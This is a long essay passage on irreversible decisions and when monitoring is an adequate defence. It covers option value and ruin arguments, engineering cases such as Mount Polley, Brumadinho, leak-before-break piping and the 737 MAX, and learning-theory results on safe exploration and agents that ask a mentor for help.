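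It also shows how much to give up. In this example, waiting is better unless the delay would use up more than 80 of the 100 units of gain. Sometimes waiting doesn't shrink the gain but requires a fee, such as the price of a study, that is due whatever the answer turns out to be. A fee of 10 would leave waiting worth 50, and any fee up to 48 would be worth paying.

The last row shows the effect of irreversibility by keeping the odds the same but letting people reverse a bad result for a total loss of 5. Acting now then becomes the best choice, and it stays the best choice as long as the loss is below 15. In such cases it makes sense to go ahead and fix things later, provided people notice a bad result while they can still reverse it. They may not, as with the deleted records whose backups were gone before anyone noticed the deletion.

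Waiting has no such value if we learn nothing from it. Without the answer, it is worth only 6, half as much as acting now. Fisher later listed three conditions for the argument to apply, which Sunstein quotes: future costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. The second is easy to forget when checking for the other two. The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. In the example, a study that was right 80% of the time would make the year's delay worth about 34, and one that was right 60% of the time would make it worth about 13, barely better than acting now.

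A decision can also become hard to reverse before it does any physical damage. Sunstein discusses an opinion by the American judge Stephen Breyer about projects that agencies start without properly studying the environmental effects. Breyer worried that, for psychological reasons, administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to abandon one that has only begun. Even a good study may therefore change nothing if it is completed when the building is almost finished, which is a reason to do the study first, even when demolition would be cheap.

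The decision is more complicated when waiting is irreversible too. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a country that waits for better climate science may lose the chance to prevent some of the warming. The judge Richard Posner therefore described early cuts in emissions as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Sunstein replies that the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either. Fisher thought that, in the abstract, the theory didn't settle whether to invest sooner or later. Sunstein concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change do justify greater spending on emissions cuts, but he reaches that conclusion by weighing the likely losses on both sides, not from irreversibility alone.

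Splitting a large decision into smaller ones can lower the stakes. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate science, advises decision-makers to order and time their choices so that they keep options open and can learn between steps. In the redwood example, the authority might log one small area and study the results.

The people who pay for the option may not be the ones who benefit from it. Sunstein notes that poor countries cannot easily afford aggressive limits on greenhouse gases, though they may also have the most to gain from preventing climate change. An average over everyone, like the ones in the table, does not show how the costs and benefits are divided.

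### Ruin, and risks that people take again and again

Quasi-option value gives caution a finite value, so a large enough benefit can justify going ahead. Taleb and colleagues argue that for some harms, no benefit is large enough to justify the risk. They borrow the idea of ruin from probability theory and insurance, where it means an unrecoverable loss, such as that of a gambler who can no longer play. For actions that might ruin a whole society or the natural world, they defend a strict precautionary principle, which requires those proposing the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

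Their best argument concerns repetition. Someone who takes a small chance of ruin and survives can use the same reasoning to justify taking it again. If the chance is $p$ each time, and each occasion is independent of the others, the chance of ruin at some point in $n$ occasions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Taking a 0.1% chance of ruin 1,000 times gives a total chance of about 63%. A committee that would reject a 63% chance of ruin might still approve all 1,000 occasions if it looked at each one separately. Lowering the chance to 0.01% per occasion reduces the total to about 10%, but over 10,000 occasions it would again reach 63%. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 occasions, the committee could allow a chance of only about 0.001% on each.

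A record without harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each occasion carries a 0.1% chance of irreversible harm, there is a 37% chance of getting through a thousand occasions unharmed, and people who did might easily conclude that there had never been any danger. Taleb and colleagues compare this to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived.

They also say that anyone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will "eventually go bust with probability 1". That is true if the risk stays the same and the person never stops, but it need not be true if each occasion makes the next one safer. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every time, the total chance of ruin stays below 0.2%, however long the series. So the calculation is a strong objection to taking the same risk indefinitely, but a single risk, or a series of rapidly falling ones, needs a separate argument.

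Taleb and colleagues argue that ruin does infinite harm, because they measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Any chance of ruin above zero would then outweigh every possible gain, since they take gains to be always finite.

The argument that a harm is infinite because it lasts forever is much weaker. By the same reasoning, a benefit that lasts forever should be infinite too, and the eradication of smallpox looks like such a benefit. If ruin is infinitely bad, it is also impossible to compare two plans that both carry some chance of it, even if one is a million times more dangerous than the other. Taleb and colleagues avoid that difficulty by treating some risks as zero in practice, on the grounds that nature has gone through trillions of small variations without ending life. This is sensible, but it ignores a chance because it is small, and no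 chance of an infinite harm would be small enough to ignore.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify caution about ruin without treating the harm as infinite, provided that the analyst counts the whole future that ruin would take away. The usual mistake is to count only the people and property at risk on the day. Suppose a community gains 10 units a year and would otherwise last another 1,000 years. If it were ruined today, it would lose 10,000 units, so a 0.1% chance of ruin is an expected loss of 10 units, or a whole year's gains. A 0.1% chance of losing only one year's gains is an expected loss of 0.01 units. Bostrom makes a related point about existential disasters: anyone who gives weight to future generations has to multiply the harm by an amount that depends on how much they discount the future.

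Ruin calculations also cannot show which activities could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues think nuclear power on a small scale calls for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an accident would be serious but local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. Their conclusion about crops depends on biological claims about how far a harmful gene would spread and what would stop it, and a reader could reject those claims while accepting the ruin argument.

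### What people can learn only by acting

The political scientist Wildavsky defends a much more adventurous approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts trial and error with "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they know it to be safe. He argues that anticipation, or trying to predict and prevent dangers in advance, is usually worse than resilience, or learning from errors and recovering in better shape. On this view, people find and improve safe practices largely by taking risks, so a society that refuses risks also stops learning how to be safe. Wildavsky was already making this case in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which he denied that the breakdown refuted him and said that accidents show risk to be a part of life.

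Medicine supports him up to a point. If the drug that kills one patient in 100,000 were tested on 3,000 volunteers, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no deaths from it. Delaying its sale would help only if the extra time went into a much bigger trial, and a trial big enough to reveal the danger would expose about as many people as the first stage of ordinary sales. Fisher's condition about learning fails here, because the information comes from acting on a limited scale and not from the passage of time alone.

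The same reasoning cannot justify a trial that might make further trials impossible, because people learn from an error only if they survive it with the means to do better next time. Bostrom rejects trial and error for existential risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He calls instead for foresight and a willingness to bear the costs of prevention. One of his examples is the first test of an atomic bomb, before which some people were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The only safe way to find out was to calculate beforehand. Later knowledge showed that ignition was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because a decision has to depend on what people know when they make it.

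The two camps partly agree. Wildavsky grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Taleb and colleagues praise progress through small trials whose mistakes stay bounded, and say that a failure provides information only if it is local. Both would presumably let a hospital try a new operation and forbid an experiment that might kill all life on Earth.

People still disagree about how much can be learned about large risks from small trials. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a coffee cup. Nearly all of the millions of earthquakes each year leave the cup intact or at most make it wobble, but one big enough will smash it. Someone who had watched the cup survive a million tremors would still know very little about the earthquake that breaks it. Wildavsky's approach works best where harm grows in proportion to the size of the trial, or where small failures have the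 same causes as large ones. Otherwise, a long run of minor mishaps can teach people to handle similar mishaps without making them any less exposed to a major one.

### The risks of being careful

Sunstein's best-known objection to precautionary principles, which appears in *Precautions & nature*, is that their strongest forms forbid the very steps they require, because regulation creates risks too. For example, a court that blocks a logging road to protect a forest may also stop foresters from removing diseased trees, letting the infection spread. Sunstein describes how American courts made an exception for such cases. Similarly, a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which bring their own risks. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) does not object to weak versions of the principle, which say only that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse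 to regulate.

Taleb and colleagues answer that his criticism fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. If going ahead might ruin everyone and holding back would do only limited harm, the two risks don't cancel out, and it is coherent to forbid one and accept the other. This reply rebuts the charge of incoherence, but it leaves open what to do when the harm from holding back is limited but very large. Golden rice, a crop modified to supply a precursor of vitamin A, is meant for poor people whose diets lack the vitamin. Taleb and colleagues call it deceitful to defend modified crops by appealing to famine, and say that there are other ways to provide vitamin A. Holding back would do little harm if those other ways reached everyone. If they don't, some people will suffer permanent harm because of the precaution, and a decision against the crop ought to take them into account.

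Their advice about how to be careful concedes more to Sunstein than their tone suggests. They warn that a new intervention against a danger may well create new dangers, and recommend removing whatever causes the threat. That is good advice when people are causing the threat, because they can stop, but it doesn't help against an asteroid. If an asteroid had a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking the Earth and ending civilisation, and the only way to deflect it carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an equal catastrophe, a rule against any action that might lead to ruin would forbid the attempt. Yet the attempt would be much safer than doing nothing, provided it was likely to work. When both acting and holding back could end in ruin, the only reasonable course is to compare the chances, uncertain as they are, and choose the option with the lower total risk of ruin.

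## How have other industries decided when monitoring is enough?

Many engineers have to decide whether they can rely on noticing trouble in a dam, a pipe or an aircraft, or whether they must build in a stronger defence from the start. Several industries have written rules for that decision, and accidents have tested most of those rules.

### Watching the ground

Soil varies from one metre to the next, and a few boreholes reveal only a little of it. A civil engineer who designs for the worst soil a site could contain may therefore spend a lot on dangers that aren't there. The observational method is cheaper. The engineer designs for the most likely conditions, measures how the ground behaves during construction, and changes the design if the ground performs worse than expected.

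The American engineer Ralph Peck gave the standard account of the method in a 1969 lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics*. He said that besides installing instruments, engineers must work out the worst conditions compatible with what they know of the site, predict what the instruments would show under those conditions, and choose in advance what to do about every foreseeable bad reading.

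Some engineers skipped that last step, as Peck had complained a few years earlier in *Past and Future of Applied Soil Mechanics*. They designed for average conditions and installed instruments, but had no plan for what to do if the readings were bad. Most of their structures stood up anyway, because engineers usually meet the likely conditions, and the designers got the credit for saving money. Peck called this an abuse of the science. He added that for some problems no measurement can give the necessary information in time to act, and that engineers should not use the method on them.

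His example was two grain elevators close to each other, on almost identical soil and carrying about the same load. After some 20 years, elevator A began to shift sideways. The movement doubled about every five years and eventually passed a foot. The alarmed owners then added support and saved the building. Elevator B showed no visible movement, so people thought it was more stable. Then minor incidents slightly changed the loads on it, and it collapsed within a day or two.

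The main difference was that elevator B also had a few slanted timber piles beneath it. They were stiff enough to prevent the early movement that had revealed the problem at elevator A, but this loaded them almost to their limit. When one or a few of them broke, the soil couldn't adjust quickly enough to hold the building. Peck admits that if the owners had consulted him, he would quite possibly have told them to measure elevator B often and do nothing unless its movement accelerated, and it would still have collapsed. An analysis of how the foundation carried its load could have warned them, since even a rough one would have shown that the slanted piles were danger spots.

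Eurocode 7, the European standard for geotechnical design, turns these limits into conditions that engineers must meet before construction starts. The lecture notes *Observational method* (2019) reproduce them. Engineers must:

- set acceptable limits for how the ground and structure behave;
- assess the range of possible behaviour, and show an acceptable probability that the actual behaviour will stay within the limits;
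- plan monitoring that will reveal a departure from the limits early enough for contingency actions to succeed;
- make sure that the instruments respond, and that people analyse the results, fast enough for the possible evolution of the system;
- plan the contingency actions.

The fourth condition concerns how fast the ground *could* change, so a slow average rate isn't enough to meet it. But the code has only 221 words on the whole method, compared with 12 pages on design by calculation, and doesn't specify how pessimistic engineers should be when they work out the possible range. The code's second generation includes the observational method as one of several ways to verify that a structure is safe, alongside calculation, prescriptive rules and testing (Schweckendiek and Korff, *2nd generation of Eurocode 7*).

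Good monitoring also doesn't help if the remedy isn't ready in time. *Stability of Natural Slopes* (1967) describes a landslide that destroyed the Lower Baker power plant near Seattle. Everyone knew about the slide, and those responsible thought they had it temporarily under control. They were still planning what to do about it when it came down.

### Two dams that gave no warning

Mines store tailings, a waste mixture of water and finely ground rock, behind large dams that they raise year by year. In 2014 the dam at the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia had problems twice.

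Monitoring worked the first time. On 24 May, after heavy rain, water began to flow over low spots in the dam's core. Crews raised all the low spots within five days. They kept watching and building over the following weeks, and this saved the dam from overtopping.

Ten weeks later, shortly after midnight on 4 August, the same dam gave way without warning. It released up to 25 million cubic metres of wastewater and mine waste and destroyed or damaged over nine kilometres of river and bank habitat, according to *Regulatory Response to the Mt. Polley Expert Panel Recommendations* (2018).

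The Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel's *Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach* (2015) attributes the breach to a layer of silt and clay, formed in a glacial lake, under the dam's Perimeter Embankment. As the dam grew heavier, the layer became prone to a kind of failure in which water can't drain from the clay fast enough, so the water pressure rises and the clay weakens as it slides. The designers' boreholes had missed the layer at that spot.

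Monitoring had influenced how large a safety margin the mine had to keep. Engineers measure a slope's margin by its factor of safety, which is the slope's available strength divided by the strength it needs to stay in place. A slope with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. In 2012 the provincial mining ministry doubted that a factor of 1.3 was enough for the dam's Main Embankment, where the usual guideline for a full reservoir was 1.5. It accepted the lower figure because the mine had set trigger levels for the instruments that measured water pressure in the ground. A year later the ministry told the mine to work towards 1.5.

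Engineers had calculated a factor of safety of 1.77 for the Perimeter Embankment near the eventual breach, but their analysis left out the weak layer. Because the result was so comfortable, they set no trigger levels for the pressure instruments there. The same mistake therefore removed both defences, by making the slope look strong enough not to need careful monitoring.

The existing monitoring could not have helped. The nearest reliable instrument for detecting sideways movement was about 300 metres from the breach, and the slope was too steep to install pressure gauges where they mattered most. The panel points out that even with perfect access, a gauge can't measure the pressure that sliding creates unless engineers know in advance where the slide will run.

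The panel's most basic objection was that the observational method is "useless without a way to respond to the observations". To hold up the slope, the mine would have needed a buttress, a bank of rock against the foot of the dam, and it had struggled to find rock for buttresses even in ordinary times. If instruments had somehow caught a fast failure as it began, nobody could have built a buttress before the dam went. The mine therefore needed the buttress regardless of the instrument readings. The engineers designing the next stage of the dam had also concluded that it needed one. They finished their design only days before the breach and planned to build the buttress in late 2014 or early 2015. The panel found that the dam would have survived with the buttress in place.

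For failures of this kind, the panel recommended a more defensive design. It wanted companies at new mines to filter most of the water out of the waste and stack what remains, and it said cost should not decide whether they do so. Design can also give people more time to respond. A wider beach of drained waste between the pond and the dam might have slowed the breach enough for emergency work.

The collapse of Dam I at Brumadinho in Brazil, on 25 January 2019, is harder than Mount Polley to attribute to having too few instruments in the wrong places. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) describes an extensively monitored dam, with survey markers along the crest, instruments for movement and water pressure inside it, and a radar scanning its face. None of them detected a precursor, and drone footage from a week earlier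 showed no sign of distress. The slope collapsed in less than ten seconds. About three quarters of the stored waste, 9.7 million cubic metres, flowed out in under five minutes. Almost 300 people died, according to The Construction Index's *Expert panel releases report on Brazilian dam collapse* (2019).

Investigators later analysed satellite images and found that the face of the dam had been sinking by less than 36 millimetres a year. That is about a tenth of a millimetre a day, which was too slow for the radar to detect and looked like the ordinary settling of an old dam.

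The waste was rich in iron, and rust had probably glued its particles together. That made it stiff, so it hardly moved under load. As with Peck's slanted piles, this resistance to movement made the danger hard to see. The bonds also made the waste brittle, so it lost most of its strength at once when they broke. Slow internal strain and heavy rain triggered the failure.

Yet field and laboratory tests before the collapse had already shown the waste suddenly losing strength, which was evidence that the dam might fail this way. The owners could have learned from these tests, but not from the monitors, that they shouldn't count on a warning. The panel doesn't discuss who should have acted on the test results. According to the mining company Vale, its outside lawyers hired the panel to investigate technical causes. In The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse,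 reports expert panel*, Lindsay Newland Bowker, who runs a database of such failures, complained that the panel's contract kept it from addressing what people most needed to know.

The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, which mining companies, investors and the United Nations Environment Programme agreed in 2020, tells owners to deal with brittle failures through conservative design, whatever might trigger them. An owner who follows it doesn't need to predict or notice the trigger.

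### Pipes that leak before they break

Nuclear regulators grant an exemption based on a similar distinction. If a large pipe in a reactor snapped, the escaping water could whip the broken ends around and wreck nearby equipment, so American plants used to need massive steel restraints around such pipes. The restraints were expensive and got in the way of pipe inspections. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to let operators leave them out if they could show that a pipe would leak, and that staff would notice, well before the pipe broke. This argument is known as leak-before-break.

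The commission's *Standard Review Plan* sets out how to make the case. Analysts assume a crack all the way through the pipe wall, large enough to leak ten times as fast as the smallest leak the plant can reliably detect. If the plant can detect one gallon a minute, for example, the assumed crack leaks ten. Analysts must then show that the crack would have to be at least twice as long to break the pipe. The two margins allow for errors in the instruments and in the calculation.

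The operator must first show that the pipe isn't prone to certain kinds of failure, including water hammer (a violent pressure surge), creep, erosion, corrosion, fatigue and brittle fracture. A pipe that fails in these ways may not leak in time to give warning. A pressure surge can burst a pipe that had no leak. Corrosion can grow a crack most of the way around a pipe before it goes through the wall anywhere, leaving little metal to hold the pipe together. Erosion can thin a whole stretch of wall at once. In 1986 a pipe thinned this way burst at the Surry plant in Virginia and killed four workers. That pipe had no exemption, but the accident shows why the commission wouldn't want to grant one to a pipe prone to erosion.

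Ruling out damage mechanisms works only if engineers know which ones are present. In 2000, inspectors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina found a crack through a weld in one of the main coolant pipes. It came from a kind of stress corrosion that engineers had not expected to matter when they first argued that such pipes would leak before they broke. The pipe did leak without breaking, but so slowly that staff learned of it from a crust of boric acid during a shutdown, not from the leak detectors. The regulator and the industry later developed a computer model to estimate how likely pipes with this kind of cracking are to rupture.

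The exemption is also limited. Operators may leave out the restraints, but the emergency cooling and the containment building must still cope with a complete break of the largest pipe, so the plant has other defences if the argument about leaks turns out to be wrong.

### How often to inspect

Airlines once overhauled most parts at fixed ages. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines argued against this in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense. They found that 89% of the kinds of parts they studied would gain nothing from an age limit, because those parts didn't become steadily more likely to fail as they aged. For many of them, it was better to look for early signs of failure and replace only the parts that showed them.

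They allowed this under three conditions. Inspectors must be able to detect that a part is losing its resistance to a particular kind of failure. A definite condition, such as a crack of a given length, must count as the sign. And the time between that sign and the failure must be reasonably consistent. Maintenance engineers now call this time the P-F interval, from potential failure to functional failure.

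Suppose inspectors can first detect a crack 1,000 flight hours before the part breaks, and the airline needs 100 hours to schedule a repair. An inspection is then useful only in the first 900 hours. If each inspection has an 80% chance of finding the crack, and a miss at one doesn't make a miss at the next more likely, the results are as follows.

| Time between inspections | Useful inspections that every crack gets | Chance that they all miss it |
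|---|---|---|
| 900 hours | 1 | 20% |
| 450 hours | 2 | 4% |
| 300 hours | 3 | 0.8% |

These figures are very sensitive to the P-F interval. If a few cracks break the part after 400 hours, the useful time shrinks to 300 hours. Even the most frequent schedule in the table then guarantees just one useful inspection, which has a 20% chance of missing the crack. An airline that used the average interval in its calculations would miss this risk, which is why the third condition requires a consistent interval.

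When a failure could kill people and no inspection can make it rare enough, Nowlan and Heap require the airline to replace the part at a safe age, if one exists, or have it redesigned.

United later had an accident after inspectors missed a warning sign. In 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of United Flight 232 broke apart in flight, and the fragments disabled the controls. More than 100 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The disk had made 760 flights since its last inspection, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a crack in it was detectable at that inspection. The interval between inspections was therefore short enough, and the weak point was the chance that a tired inspector would find a small crack in a large disk. The table puts that chance at 80%, but the true figure may have been different.

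### When a chemical plant is too fast for people

Chemical plants and refineries usually judge whether monitoring is enough by the process safety time. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in such plants, defines this as the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety function has to bring the plant to a safe state within that time.

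In a hypothetical example, a reactor vessel's cooling fails at noon, and the vessel will burst at 12:20 unless it stops heating up. A high-temperature alarm goes off at 12:12. An operator needs ten minutes to work out what is wrong and shut off the feed, and the contents take another three minutes to stop heating up, so the response finishes at 12:25, five minutes too late. An automatic valve triggered by the same alarm could close within a minute and make the vessel safe by 12:16. The alarm is a defence only when paired with the valve, because the operator's response takes too long to prevent the burst.

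If even the automatic valve is too slow, designers need a defence that doesn't depend on detection, such as a smaller or stronger vessel. The standard also allows designers to assume at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protection layer that runs on the plant's ordinary control system, including an alarm that prompts an operator.

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 shows that having plenty of time to respond doesn't help if nobody knows there is a problem. Soon after three in the morning, the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck while a pipeline was still filling it. The tank didn't overflow until about half past five, so the staff had well over two hours to act. But the alarms that should have warned them relied on the stuck gauge. A separate switch should have shut off the flow at the last moment, but it failed because the people who used it didn't know that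 its test lever had to be padlocked in place. The petrol vapour exploded at one minute past six and injured more than 40 people.

### Nuclear material and the speed of inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. This is a harder problem, because a government may be trying to build a bomb before inspectors notice. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that some has gone missing.

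| Material | Time to convert it | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals roughly follow the conversion times, but in the first two rows the country could finish the conversion before the inspectors are due to notice. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to respond, which can be months or years. After the inspectors raise the alarm, the agency's board has to consider the matter and may refer it to the UN Security Council, and governments then have to agree on what to do. When that time is included, the goals are too slow in every row.

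The agency's standard agreement with member countries aims at timely detection of diversion and at deterrence "by the risk of early detection"; the agency doesn't claim to stop diversion in the act. The prospect of discovery a month later may well deter a government, but is less likely to if the government expects to have a bomb by then or is about to go to war anyway. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that was under the agency's safeguards, and the 1991 war ended the attempt.

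If nuclear material can be moved faster than anyone can react, the remedy is to have less of it. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by an American government committee, made this argument as early as 1946. It concluded that inspection alone could not make it safe for rival countries to run the most dangerous nuclear activities, and proposed putting those activities under an international authority. Governments never adopted that plan, but later agreements used the same reasoning on a smaller scale. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited how much uranium the country could hold and how far it could enrich it. American officials said these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors became more useful partly because the limits left more time to act on what they found.

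### Pilots as the response

The weak point in Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX was an assumption about pilots. The aircraft had a new automatic function, MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. If a faulty sensor triggered MCAS at the wrong time, Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and start correcting it within about four seconds, a figure based on long-standing guidance from the US regulator. Boeing therefore rated the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty part could cause the failure. With the lower rating, Boeing let MCAS depend on a single sensor at a time.

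That sensor gave wrong readings on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots coped when the nose went down by itself. It had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause this, so the test pilots didn't face the fault's other effects. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, while other warnings showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, and MCAS could start pushing the nose down again five seconds after they corrected it.

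Boeing also had evidence that some pilots would be slower. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. A crew did bring the Lion Air aircraft under control the day before it crashed, with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The response was therefore possible, but the assessment depended on two busy pilots managing it nearly every time without a third pilot's help.

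Before the aircraft could fly again, the US regulator required changes so that preventing a crash after one sensor fails no longer depends mainly on pilots reacting quickly. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It can act only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't push the nose down so hard that pilots can't pull it back up with the control column. Pilots also get better training.

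### What the rules have in common

In most of these industries, the rules specify the types of failure for which an operator may rely on monitoring, and require another defence for the rest. Instruments are enough for a slope that creeps for years, but one that may fail in seconds needs a buttress. A pipe that would leak before it breaks can do without restraints unless it is prone to water hammer. A part whose cracks grow predictably can stay in service between inspections, but a dangerous part whose cracks don't grow predictably needs an age limit or a new design. The safeguards goals fit this pattern least well, since they tolerate a gap that inspectors can't close. There the other defence has to come from limits on the material itself, which countries have to negotiate.

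Someone still has to decide which type of failure they face, usually before it has happened. At Mount Polley and V.C. Summer, and in the 737 MAX, the written rule was less of a problem than the belief that the hazard was manageable. A lack of warning signs can't confirm that belief, because a brittle dam also shows none before it fails. Better evidence came from studying how each system would fail. It included tests on the waste at Brumadinho, the load on Peck's slanted piles, and a test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator. An operator who hasn't done that work, or can't, has no good reason to assume that monitoring will catch a failure.

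## Can safety be learned from mistakes when one mistake may be final?

The engineers at Brumadinho could have learned of the danger from tests and calculations, but a system that learns by trial and error often starts without these. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how well such a system can perform, has exact results about when trial and error is safe, but most of the reassuring ones assume that no single mistake matters very much.

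### Regret and the two doors

Theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is the total reward that the best policy would have earned minus the total that the learner earned. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If a learner earns one unit less than the best policy on each of its first 100 steps, and matches it afterwards, its regret is 100. That averages 0.01 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.0001 over a million. The average shrinks because the learner can still earn reward after its early mistakes.

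Suppose the learner faces two unmarked doors. Behind one it earns one unit per step forever, behind the other it earns nothing, and it can't leave after going through either door. If it picks the left door with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-p)T$ when the left door is the good one and $pT$ when the right door is. One of these is always at least $T/2$, so no strategy has a better worst case than tossing a coin. If the learner could leave, it could try each door once and lose only about one unit.

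Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describe how other theorists avoid it. Some assume that someone regularly resets the learner to its starting point. Others assume that the learner can always get back to where it was. A third approach compares the learner only with the best it could do from its present position. By that measure, a learner behind the wrong door is doing perfectly, since nothing it could do there would earn more. All three approaches either assume that mistakes are recoverable or don't count the ones that aren't. Wildavsky's case for trial and error also depends on mistakes being recoverable, as does the practice of releasing AI systems in stages and learning from each release.

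That leaves two other ways to help the learner. It can know something about the doors beforehand, or it can ask someone.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Much of this work uses Markov decision processes, models in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Theorists commonly assume that such a process is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as assuming that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They point out that most physical systems would break before exploring very much. A helicopter, for example, can't fly back to its pad after a crash, so the assumption doesn't hold for it.

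Their remedy is to let the learner explore only with policies that keep it able to return to where it started. The designer chooses a safety level, say 98%. A policy is acceptable if, when someone recalls the learner at an unpredictable moment, the learner has at least a 98% chance of being able to return, given its beliefs about the world.

The definition applies to whole policies instead of banning every action that can't be undone, because the same action can be part of a safe policy and an unsafe one. A bridge, for example, may hold for two crossings but not for fifty. Moldovan and Abbeel also require a single return plan that is likely enough to work across all the possibilities the learner takes seriously. If there are two paths back and only one is open, the learner may be sure that it could return and still not know which path to take. Deciding whether any acceptable policy exists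 is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, although it rules out some safe policies.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre patch of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured how much each version learned in 15,000 steps by how much its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell.

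| Required chance of being able to return | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped the rover learn here, but only up to a point, since the rover that learned most was allowed a 30% chance of not getting back. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet. Someone still has to choose how much risk to allow, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

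The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the rover's beliefs, which came partly from satellite measurements of the real terrain. A later method, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), likewise needs a set of starting points already known to be safe, and explores cautiously outwards from them. Without such knowledge, these methods can only restrict what the learner does. In the example of the two doors, a learner that required a way back would never leave the corridor.

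### Learners that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, in a dangerous world, a learner guaranteed to find the best policy in the end will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

The paper's result concerns asymptotically optimal learners. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such a learner's prospects approach the best available from its current situation. This standard forgives all early mistakes and even counts a learner in a trap as optimal. Yet any learner that meets it will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. For an advanced agent in the real world, incapacitation would be a great loss of ability, since even ordinary objects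 can provide such an opportunity. The paper gives the example of a pen, which staff in mental hospitals know a patient could use for self-harm.

The proof relies on the fact that past experience can't rule out a large future reward. Suppose a learner has pressed a certain button 1,000 times with poor results and decides never to press it again. In one possible world consistent with everything it has seen, press number 1,001 brings the greatest possible reward forever. The learner would then fall short of the best policy for all time, so an asymptotically optimal learner has to keep returning to the button, however often the results are poor. It must also keep trying every other course of action it could follow. If one of them carries a chance of destruction that never falls below some fixed level, repeating it without end makes destruction certain, as with the repeated risks of ruin described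 earlier.

The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, because a learner that found one could stop experimenting. Cohen and colleagues add that the theorem's conclusion holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents already in the literature.

This result concerns the infinite long run and doesn't establish when the disaster would happen. It also doesn't apply to a learner that isn't required to find the best policy eventually. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable world by its probability, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring once further experiments no longer seem worth the risk. People do much the same. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he would never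 know.

### Asking before acting

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that gets outside help by leaving exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over falls to zero. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how much help is enough. Their model fits problems where one mistake may be final much better than ordinary regret does.

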